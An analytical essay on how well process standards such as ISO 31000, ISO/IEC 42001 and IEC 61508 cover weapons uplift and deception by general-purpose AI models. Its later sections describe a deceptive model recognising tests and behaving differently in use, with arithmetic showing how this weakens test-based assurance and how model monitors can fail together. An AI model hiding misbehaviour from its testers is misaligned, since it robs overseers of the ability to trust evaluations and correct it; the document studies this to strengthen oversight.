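# Can Generic Process Standards Capture the Hazards of General-Purpose AI Models?

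## Process standards, and the hazards they are asked to cover

A process standard sets out, in order, the steps an organisation should take to identify, assess and act on risks, and the records it should keep as evidence. It does not set the level of safety a product must reach, and it usually leaves the organisation to decide which risks to look for. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish process standards for many industries, and now for artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. These models are difficult for process standards to cover because some of the harm they could cause comes from their abilities, even when nothing is faulty.

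Suppose a company that develops general-purpose AI models holds a certificate for its AI management system. An outside auditor has checked its policies, risk assessments and records against the standard and found that they meet it. The company then trains a model that could help a novice make a weapon capable of killing many people. Nobody planned this ability, no customer wanted it, and nothing in the model is broken. Whether the standard requires anyone at the company to notice the ability depends first on what kind of standard it is.

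### Three kinds of standard

A performance standard sets a measurable result that the product must achieve. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide to the standards behind the European Union's AI Act, gives the example of lead in food. Experts settle on a limit in parts per million, and a laboratory tests a sample against it. The people who apply the limit need not be experts. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), written for committees that draft safety standards, gives the similar example of a required stopping distance for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h.

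ISO chose a process standard for medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), or ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and check that the controls work. They must also set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A pacemaker company and a thermometer company can therefore follow the same standard and set their own risk limits.

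A management system standard is a process standard for a whole organisation, which can be certified as conforming to it. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). ISO describes it as a way of managing AI risks and opportunities across an organisation, through a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". ISO 14001 is an older management system standard, for environmental management. The introduction to the final draft of its 2026 edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems*, warns, as the previous edition did (ISO, 2015), that two organisations with similar activities can have different performance goals "yet both can conform". A factory with a lax emissions target may therefore hold the same certificate as one with a strict target.

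*Legal Requirements* (Lüth, 2025), from a university course on safety-critical systems, distinguishes certifying that an organisation is able in principle to make a conforming product from certifying that a particular product conforms. The company in the example has a certificate for its management system but not for its model.

One good reason to write standards this way is that numerical limits require long experience with a narrow class of products. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts drafting Europe's AI standards can produce such limits for a field so varied and young, and expect them to specify processes that rely on expert judgement instead. A process can also cover hazards that the drafting committee never thought of. According to ISO/IEC, the "critical issue" for drafters is who assesses the risk. The committee can assess specific, known hazards itself, or it can leave the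 standard's users to identify hazards and assess their risks. Leaving this to users covers a wider range of hazards, but the committee no longer controls which ones are included.

### The risk management loop

Most risk management standards follow similar steps, and ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, sets out the generic version. It covers any type of risk in any industry. It contains only guidelines, so companies cannot be certified to it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

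The loop starts with the organisation setting the scope of the exercise, including which activities it covers and which objectives are at stake. The organisation then sets risk criteria, which specify how much risk, and of what type, it may take in pursuit of those objectives. Next, people in the organisation identify and describe risks, including those whose sources they do not control. They should allow for emerging risks, gaps in their knowledge and their own biases. They then analyse the consequences and likelihood of the risks. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques.

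In evaluation, the organisation compares the results of the analysis with the criteria. It may then decide to do nothing further, analyse more, consider treatment or reconsider the objectives. Treatment can mean abandoning the activity, removing the source of the risk, changing the likelihood or consequences, sharing the risk through insurance, keeping it by informed decision, or taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. If no treatment is sufficient, the organisation records the risk and keeps it under review. It monitors, consults and keeps records throughout, and repeats the steps as circumstances change.

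A careful developer could catch the weapon hazard in this loop. Its staff might ask at the identification stage what a malicious user could do with the model, and might then treat the risk by withholding the model. A less careful developer could limit the scope to its paying customers, or not think of weapons. It could then carry out every later step correctly and still miss the worst risk, because evaluation covers only the risks already identified. Even if the developer did identify the risk, it would still decide how much of it to accept.

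ISO 31000 also defines risk in relation to the organisation, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own. The people whom the weapon might kill count as stakeholders, since the term covers anyone whom the organisation's decisions can affect, and the organisation should consider its obligations and its stakeholders' views when it sets risk criteria. But their safety is then one consideration in a company's decision about its own goals.

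### Harm, hazard and intended use

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the overall structure of ISO 31000 but prefers Guide 51 for the content, on the ground that protecting human life is the main purpose of managing risks from the most capable general-purpose systems.

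None of these definitions mentions a defect. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, notes in its lexicon of risk terms that the standard definition of hazard is broad and covers products, substances and processes. A model that can explain how to make a weapon is a potential source of harm in the ordinary sense of the words.

Guide 51 is less accommodating on two other points. The first is the word "safe", which ISO/IEC takes to mean protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". By that account, a product can count as safe while it carries a hazard that nobody has recognised. The guide does caution drafters that a clean incident record does not necessarily imply a low risk, a useful warning for a technology with a short history.

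The other point is intended use, which ISO/IEC defines as use in line with the information that comes with a product or, where there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. In practice it is the use for which a supplier specifies the product, and most safety standards start from it. The guide adds "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It gives children, the elderly and people with disabilities as examples of the people concerned, and swallowing bleach as an example of misuse. A person who sets out to build a weapon is a different sort of user. Malice is arguably quite predictable when millions of people have access to a product, and the wording allows manufacturers to treat it as foreseeable misuse but does not require them to.

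Intended use is a weak starting point for a general-purpose model, because its supplier can describe the purpose as answering questions or writing software, which narrows down very little. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers have to look beyond intended uses. They find the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for systems whose abilities change with the prompt, the connected tools and the surrounding software. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

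### Layers

In safety engineering, the established remedy for the vagueness of generic standards is to add more specific ones on top. ISO/IEC recommends a structure in which basic safety standards cover concepts and requirements common to a wide range of products, group standards cover a family of similar products, and product standards cover a single type. Each specialised standard covers only its own subject and refers to the broader ones for everything else.

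The best-known case is IEC 61508, the generic standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the first part of the standard, gives it the status of a basic safety publication. Its major objectives include helping technical committees write standards for their own products and sectors, and serving engineers where no such standard exists. The method, as Lüth explains it, begins with the machine or plant in its unprotected state. If the risk is too high, the engineer adds a protective system, and develops that system with more care the more harm its failure could do, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. The engineer has to identify the hazards to which this method and scale are applied.

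Sector standards adapt IEC 61508 to particular industries. *Standards*, a reference list from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), includes IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 61513 for nuclear power, EN 50128 for railway software and ISO 26262 for cars. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes its machinery standard as specific to that sector but "within the framework of IEC 61508". Some standards are more specific still and cover single pieces of equipment, such as protective devices that work without contact. Lüth tells students to use the most specific standard there is. IEC 61508 itself changes slowly. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts the next one in early 2027.

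AI has the beginnings of a comparable stack. Documents on vocabulary, risk management and management systems form the bottom layer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, sits beside them, and a draft ISO/IEC specification with the same main title will add worked examples. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, has the "EN" prefix that marks a European standard.

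| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI terms and concepts | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 23053 | Framework for describing systems that use machine learning | Published |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Published December 2023; Slovenian "EN" edition 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI systems | Technical report, January 2024 |
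| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Functional safety and AI, examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed April 2026 |
| European standards for the AI Act | High-risk AI systems | In drafting and behind schedule, July 2025 |

The European standards in the last row have a legal function that the others lack. They are to be harmonised standards, which means that the European Commission requests them and, if satisfied, cites them in the EU's Official Journal. As Pouget and colleagues explain, a company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, but the "EN" prefix alone does not create that presumption.

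Compared with functional safety, AI has few specialised standards built on its generic ones. The 2024 technical report covers AI inside a protective function, conventional protection around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing protective functions. These uses are closer to controlling a robot arm than to answering questions about chemistry. Ziosi and colleagues observe that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, mainly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose ones. ISO 26262 adapts generic functional safety requirements to cars, but no document in the table does the same for general-purpose AI models, which the EU has left to a code of practice.

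### Uplift and deception

Uplift and deception are harder for process standards to cover than most hazards. Uplift is the added ability to cause serious harm that a person gains from a model, compared with a stated baseline. If a novice with a search engine and a library would succeed at a dangerous task one time in a hundred, and three times in a hundred with the model, the uplift is two percentage points. It would look larger against a baseline of no help at all. Deception means that a model causes false beliefs in its developers, testers or users in pursuit of some outcome. This definition concerns the model's behavior and leaves open whether the model has subjective experience.

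Engineers usually picture a hazard as a malfunction, such as a valve that sticks, a sensor that wears out, or a programming mistake that stays in the software until the wrong conditions arise. Safety engineers call the last kind a systematic failure, one built in by an error of specification, design or software, and distinguish it from random wear. Uplift is neither, because the model gives a correct and helpful answer, as its designers trained it to do, and a person does the harm. Ordinary engineering improvements can increase the hazard, since a more accurate model is more useful to that person. Such hazards are capability-driven, meaning they arise from what the model can do even when it works as designed.

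Functional safety still partly applies here. A developer may add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, which is a protective system that can fail when needed, much like an emergency shutdown valve. An engineer could analyse it along the lines of IEC 61508. But the analysis starts from the risk of the unprotected system, which requires knowing what the model can do and for whom. Judged by Guide 51's elements of probability, much of the information needed to estimate that risk is missing. An uplift study can estimate how much more likely an attempt is to succeed, but it cannot by itself show how many people would try or how often the police would stop them.

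Deception can make test results misleading. A language model processes the text of its own test, whereas a car's brakes have no information about the inspection when their stopping distance is measured. If the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently from the way it does in use. The tester would then record its behaviour in the test accurately but draw the wrong conclusion about its behaviour in use.

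Existing methods rely heavily on the assumption that a system does not recognise tests and behave differently in them. IEC 61508 allows engineers, in some circumstances, to rely on a record of past use in place of systematic development. Lüth lists what a sound statistical argument from past use needs: previous use to the same specification, independent tests, and perfect detection of failure. A deceptive model undermines the last two. It may behave well in separate tests for the same reason, that it recognised them as tests, and the failures that matter are the ones it conceals. A thousand clean results could then be little stronger evidence than ten. Ordinary software can also defeat a test if a programmer writes it to do so, but a deceptive model can do so without anyone having intended it.

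### Permitting, requiring and measuring

To ask whether a standard "covers" uplift or deception is to run together three questions, and the answers can differ.

A standard permits an organisation to consider a hazard if the standard's scope and definition of risk are broad enough to include it. ISO 31000 easily meets this test because it applies to any type of risk. A standard that deals only with malfunctions would fail it for harm from a product that works as intended. Permission is useful to a willing developer, who can fit the new hazard into existing procedures, but an unwilling developer can leave it out without consequence.

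A standard requires developers to address a hazard only if it applies "shall" to that hazard by name, or to a class that plainly includes it, so that an auditor could fail a developer who ignored it. In the usage that ISO spells out for medical devices, "shall" marks what is mandatory for compliance, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An instruction to assess risks does not meet this test if the organisation can choose which risks to assess, even if the instruction uses "shall". An auditor could object if a developer did no assessment, but would have no clear ground for objecting if the assessment left out weapons.

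Does the standard supply a way to measure the risk and to accept or reject it? The answer is a full yes if the standard follows ISO/IEC's advice to drafters on performance-based measures, which is to name the risks the standard is meant to control, state how well each measure must perform, and explain in detail how to check that it does. For uplift, that would mean a test with a stated baseline and a result above which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. For deception, the test would have to include some evidence that the model was not manipulating the result. The answer is a weaker yes if the standard sets no numbers but requires the developer to make a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and gives someone else the power to reject it. The answer is no if the organisation chooses its own test and limit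 and judges for itself whether it has passed.

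## What theory says a process standard can and cannot do

The main advantage of a generic process standard over a list of hazards is that it doesn't specify which hazards to consider, so a risk register can include any hazard that someone can describe. A committee listing the hazards of AI in 2015 would probably have left out chatbots that help people make weapons, and would later have had to amend its standard. A developer with a risk process can add that hazard to its register on the day a tester notices it, and the existing steps of analysis, evaluation, treatment and review then apply. IEC makes much the same argument for IEC 61508, which it describes as "conceived with a rapidly developing technology in mind". IEC rarely revises the standard, so it needs that flexibility.

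Process standards also cover how a product is developed, which tests of the finished product miss. In a common position on safety-critical software, ONR, the British nuclear regulator, and its counterparts abroad treat it as widely accepted that assessors cannot rely only on testing the code, and that the quality of the methods for specifying, designing and writing it also matters.

The later steps of the risk management loop apply only to hazards that the organisation has listed. An organisation can therefore breach those requirements by listing a hazard and handling it badly, but not by leaving it off the list. Even a neutral process, which treats all listed hazards alike, gives the organisation a reason to keep its list short.

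The standards also require companies to identify hazards, and an auditor can object if staff did this carelessly. In an old industry, the auditor can support the objection by comparing the list of hazards with decades of accident reports. No such reports exist for a new ability of an AI model. Neutrality lets a developer record a hazard that the drafting committee did not foresee, but only if someone at the company thinks of it.

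The next steps are to estimate the risk and decide whether it is tolerable. IEC 61508 describes them in enough detail to check whether they work for uplift and deception.

### How IEC 61508 works

The IEC uses the term "equipment under control" for the machine, plant or vehicle that could do harm. Engineers design safety functions to reduce the equipment's risk from its unprotected level to a tolerable one. A safety function is an action that keeps the equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a particular hazardous event occurs. In a chemical plant, the action might be closing a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit. The sensor, computer and valve that carry out the action form the safety-related system.

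Suppose the pressure in the vessel rises dangerously about once every ten years, and the tolerable frequency of an explosion is once in 20,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. That target falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 3. SILs have two scales, one for functions that act occasionally, on demand, and one for functions that act frequently or continuously.

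| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC does not assign a level to any particular function or prescribe how to work one out. It does limit the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for a single safety-related system to 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which IEC considers the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

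Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware failures fairly well, because they have statistics on how long components last and can work out how much a spare component helps. Software does not wear out. In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that software faults are present from the beginning, so a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Its failures look random only because the inputs that expose the faults arrive at random.

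Engineers cannot easily give software a safety margin the way they can make a bridge stronger than its traffic requires. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events, and seldom because of too much of some measurable stress.

IEC therefore treats systematic failures differently. It accepts that their probability "cannot in general be quantified" and relies on requirements drawn from industrial experience. For software, these include tables of techniques that engineers select according to the SIL. The first edition had ten main tables, for stages from the safety requirements to the final assessment, and more detailed ones on matters such as coding standards and static analysis (examining code without running it). The 2025 draft of the third edition keeps the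 guide to selecting techniques as a mandatory annex.

IEC 61508 allows engineers who meet all its requirements to claim that the safety function has reached its numerical target. For software, a SIL therefore mainly describes how the software was developed, and engineers infer a failure rate from that. The inference depends on the development techniques working, which is an empirical question. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls it an apparent oddity that nobody has to demonstrate the reliability of the software itself. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes it as astonishing that users of the standard still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the resulting system.

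### Applying the method to uplift

To apply this method to a model that might help a novice build a weapon, an engineer would have to treat the model as the equipment under control. If the model were part of the protective system, its abilities would fall outside the standard, because IEC excludes hazards, such as electric shock, that arise from the protective equipment itself.

IEC also requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, which is a firmer demand than Guide 51's reference to reasonably foreseeable misuse. The notes refer to cybersecurity standards, so the drafters probably had attacks on the equipment in mind. But the wording is broad enough to include a user with bad intentions, so the analysis could begin.

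A process standard becomes hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model when the engineer needs to estimate how often a hazard will arise. Plant records show how often the pressure in a vessel rises, but nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, and that number may change once one of them succeeds. It is also hard to define what should trigger a safeguard. In a plant, the trigger can be a pressure reading above a set limit, but a student, a doctor and a poisoner may ask a model the same question about a toxin in the same words.

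Most importantly, SIL targets measure departures from a specification, so the method has no failure to count when a model that meets its specification provides uplift. The specification could forbid answers that provide uplift, making any such answer a systematic failure, but this works only for answers it identifies. To write that specification, the engineer must already know which answers would raise a novice's chances, which is the information they lacked to begin with.

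Researchers can measure uplift directly, but they need large experiments when success is rare. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, as in the earlier example, an experiment would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result would still not be a failure rate that an engineer could look up in the SIL table.

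The safety function is the step that transfers best. It would take the form of a filter on dangerous requests, but such filters are often machine learning systems themselves. The 2025 IEC draft of Part 1 sorts AI software into three classes by how far existing functional safety methods can assure it. The standard would apply to class I, and to class II with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft extends the SIL concept to the hardware that runs the software but does not list the software itself. A filter built on a large language model would probably fall into class III.

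### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued, including in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), that safety and reliability are different properties. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most probably, sensors in the landing legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software each worked as specified, and the accident came from their interaction.

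Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines at several levels, from a valve controller to a company's managers and its regulator, enforce safety constraints on the system. Each of these controllers acts on a picture of the system's state, which it updates from feedback. Accidents happen when the control is inadequate, whether or not a component has broken.

The matching hazard analysis method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the constraints that would prevent them, then draws the control structure. For each control action, they ask whether harm could result from omitting it, performing it, performing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it too long or stopping it too soon.

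Some of the literature on IEC 61508 supports Leveson's distinction. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the standard's criteria for "safety integrity" are really criteria for the reliability of a safety function. Littlewood and Strigini observe that hardware evaluations usually ignore design faults, although many accidents that involved no software seem to stem from the design of a system or of the procedures for using it.

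Uplift fits this approach far better than a search for malfunctions, because giving a dangerous person access to a capable model is an unsafe control action even if the model works perfectly. The controllers include the staff who train the model, those who decide on its release, the account checks and the filter. Deception also fits, as corrupted feedback, because the people deciding on release act on test results that give them a false picture of the model.

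A standard that required an analysis of this kind would make it harder to overlook a hazard just because nothing was broken. But the analyst still chooses which losses to consider at the start, so if a company leaves out mass casualties, even a careful analysis will not cover them. STPA also produces safety constraints and scenarios, not probabilities, so it cannot determine whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers and researchers have so far made only limited use of system safety engineering for the most capable AI systems.

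### What a clean test record proves

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. European guidance for large aeroplanes limits the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, according to Sassofia (2024), a training company. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if the goal is fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one, each condition may cause no more than one accident in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of experiencing a given failure at least once in 30 years.

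Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate in advance, for a simple mathematical reason. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives np ≈ 3, or

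p ≈ 3/n

A bound of one in a million therefore needs 3 million trials without a failure. Likewise, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years of continuous running for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines. In Ladkin and Littlewood's tables for engineers, 99% confidence raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.6.

Butler and Finelli considered whether fixing bugs during testing could shorten the time needed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to about 0.0008 with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the rarest faults take the longest to find.

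Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. The observer could conclude from such a test that the program will probably run for a million hours only if they had believed nearly that much beforehand.

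A good development process could be the source of that prior belief, and Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how strong a belief it can support. Suppose all n products of a method have met their reliability target, and the observer had no other opinion about the method. The expected probability that the next product will meet its target is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product will miss its target is one in twelve. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take about a million successful products. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is hard to justify for an AI model with new abilities.

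Regulators have responded to this limit in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini found that certifiers of civil aircraft software relied on good practice and documentation and set no numerical target for software errors, an approach the two researchers considered insufficient. Looking back in 2011, they noted that others had used the same mathematics to defend this approach, arguing that nobody can reasonably demand an impossible demonstration.

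The British nuclear regulator's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (ONR, 2023), gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand as the best figure an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system. To claim a probability much lower than about 0.3, the operator needs a robust justification, which normally has two parts. The first shows excellence in production, which is roughly what a process standard covers. The second is a searching examination of the finished system by people independent of its suppliers. If the examination uncovers many faults, the evidence about production loses its value too.

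Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objects that engineers can sometimes measure software reliability. Because they cannot always do so, a standard's drafters are unlikely to make measurement an explicit objective, and a company that does only what the standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk.

This objection applies partly to language models, because a developer can run millions of prompts through a model in parallel, so three million trials are practical. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers made very large simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts then shifted to whether the test setup and the method for judging the answers could be trusted.

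### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n rule depends on strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures and test inputs with exactly the same distribution as those in use. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's operating records contain no use of this mode, but a customer's equipment occasionally sends the combination by chance, and the software stops performing its critical function. The supplier's inputs differed from the customer's only in lacking this combination, but that was enough to make the long failure-free record a poor guide.

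A deceptive model could have a similar hidden switch, except that the signal would be anything that distinguishes a test from real use. Assume that the model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, and that it recognises a share q of the trials. Let p now be the probability of misbehaviour in a trial that it does not recognise. The probability of misbehaviour in a randomly chosen trial is (1 − q)p, and the earlier calculation gives

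p ≈ 3/(n(1 − q))

Only the n(1 − q) unrecognised trials carry information. With 3 million clean trials, the bound weakens as follows.

| Share of trials recognised (q) | Informative trials | 95% upper bound on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

As q approaches 1, the test provides no bound. The benefit of more trials grows only in proportion to their number, so making the tests realistic enough to lower q from 0.99 to 0.9 helps as much as running ten times as many trials.

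The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that those the model does not recognise as tests represent real use, that the tester notices all misbehaviour and that the model does not change between testing and release. It also assumes that the model does not mistake real use for a test. If it did, it would behave better in use than the bound suggests.

Two further assumptions are more worrying. The first is that recognition does not depend on a trial's content. A model may find the most tempting scenarios easiest to recognise, because testers write those with the most care. The unrecognised trials would then be mostly harmless, and the true bound would be worse than the formula gives. The second is that the tester knows q. Researchers have measured evaluation awareness in current models, but a model that conceals misbehaviour might also conceal that it has recognised a test. If the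 tester estimates q at 0.99 and the true value is 0.999, the bound is ten times too optimistic.

Malicious users cause a related problem even for an honest model. The arithmetic treats inputs as random draws, but an attacker searches for the rare input that gets past the safeguards and can then reuse or share it. A failure rate of one in a million among ordinary users therefore does not describe an attacker's chance of success.

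### Evidence beyond the tests

One reply is that researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, and set those trials aside. This helps show how many trials are informative, but it doesn't add any. In the case where q is 0.99, suppose a detector catches 90% of the recognised trials with no false alarms. That would leave 327,000 of the 3 million trials, of which only 30,000 are informative. A tester who treated all 327,000 as informative would calculate a bound about eleven times too low.

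Researchers could also alter a model's internal activity so that it treats every test as real use. If this worked perfectly, q would fall to zero and the original bound would hold again, but only for the altered model. Someone would still have to show that the alteration changed nothing else that affects the model's behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini raise a similar objection to mathematical proofs of software, which apply to a formal description of the product rather than to the product itself.

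A second approach is to reduce reliance on the software by putting safeguards outside it, which is how the nuclear industry manages with a limit of 10⁻⁴. Two independent barriers that each fail once in a thousand times would both fail together once in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions improved reliability less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. A model that monitors another model may fail on the same inputs, especially if both were trained on similar data.

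ONR is cautious about such combinations and tells inspectors that several low-grade computer-based systems should together count for no more than about a tenfold reduction in risk. If a plant needs diverse safety systems for its most important functions and one relies on a computer, another should work without a computer. For weapons uplift, a rough counterpart to that non-computer system would be a supplier of dangerous materials who checks each buyer's identity.

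The other main option is to limit use. If a test supports a bound of one misbehaviour per 10,000 uses, then 1,000 uses would produce at most 0.1 expected cases, and a billion uses could produce 100,000. A developer can start with a few vetted customers and expand access as experience accumulates. When nobody can demonstrate that software is safe, Littlewood and Strigini say the choices are to deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or accept a less stringent requirement early in its life. They regard the last choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence alone should not settle.

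Aviation also has a precedent for hazards whose probability nobody can estimate. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, exempts certain cabin safety equipment from the usual analysis of failure probabilities because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. The regulator instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. A comparable rule for AI would name weapons uplift as a hazard and prescribe safeguards against it, without waiting for an estimate of how many people will try to use a model for that purpose.

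## What the general AI standards say about these hazards

The AI management system standard has no such rule. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001, is the standard an auditor would use to certify the company in the opening example. Some developers of general-purpose models already hold certificates for it. The European edition of March 2026 reproduces the ISO/IEC text unchanged. The text shows what an auditor could insist on, though auditors may ask for more or accept less in practice.

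### ISO/IEC 42001 from scope to certificate

A company begins by setting the scope of its management system. It must consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, its role in relation to them, and the internal and external issues that affect its results. It then sets and records the boundaries. If they cover only part of a larger company, ISO/IEC treats that part as the whole organisation, so a developer could certify the division that sells finished models and leave out its research division. This may not matter much for uplift, provided the product division examines what it sells, but it matters more for deception because the first people a model could deceive are the researchers who train and test it.

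Under this part of the standard, every organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". A company may conclude that it is not, but one that never considers the question fails a requirement. The standard has no equivalent requirement for weapons or for deception by a model. Law can partly fill this gap, because top management must commit to meeting the requirements that apply to the company. If a law obliges a developer to assess weapons uplift, an auditor can raise the matter on that ground.

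The company must next set criteria for which risks are acceptable. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft of the European edition, sets no limit for any risk at this step, and a note lets the company choose its definition of risk. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, but a company may instead use Guide 51's definition, which focuses on harm. One developer could refuse to release a model that raises a novice's chance of building a weapon by two percentage points, while another could define unacceptable risk as the loss of a major customer. For deception, a company could accept any model that gives no deceptive answers in its usual tests, even if the model easily recognises them as tests.

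In the risk assessment, the company must identify risks that help or hinder it in achieving its AI objectives, which it sets itself. A company that aims to prevent mass casualties would therefore have to assess uplift, but one that aims only for accurate answers would not. The company must also assess consequences for individuals and societies, but only for the risks it has identified. It must estimate the realistic likelihood of those risks "where applicable". This wording lets a willing developer treat uplift as serious without guessing how many people will attempt an attack, but it also lets a less willing one avoid an awkward estimate.

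The assessment process must also be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". An auditor concerned about deception could use the word "valid" to ask how the company knows that its models behave the same way outside tests. But the requirement applies to the risk assessment as a whole and sets no conditions for testing a model. A model that recognises its tests could give consistent results in them and still behave differently elsewhere.

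The impact assessment comes closest to requiring work on uplift. ISO/IEC defines it as a formal, documented process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses effects on individuals, groups and societies, so it starts from the people affected, regardless of the company's objectives. It must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the company must consider the results in its risk assessment. An auditor could argue that foreseeable misuse includes requests for help with a weapon but, as with Guide 51, the wording leaves this unclear. The standard also does not prescribe a method for measuring the effect.

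ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on this step and has a section on system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), groups benefits and harms under headings that include safety, privacy, reliability, transparency and fairness. Uplift fits under safety and misuse. Deception could go under transparency or reliability, but an assessor would more naturally use those headings for a system that is hard to explain or sometimes wrong.

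After assessing the risks, the company chooses controls. Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine groups, on subjects such as policies, data, suppliers and the life cycle of a system. The company must compare its own controls with the list, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one, and justify what it includes and excludes. Under CEN's text, it can justify excluding a control on the grounds that the risk assessment did not find it necessary. So if the assessment omits a hazard, the controls may not address it. The company's own management approves whatever risk remains.

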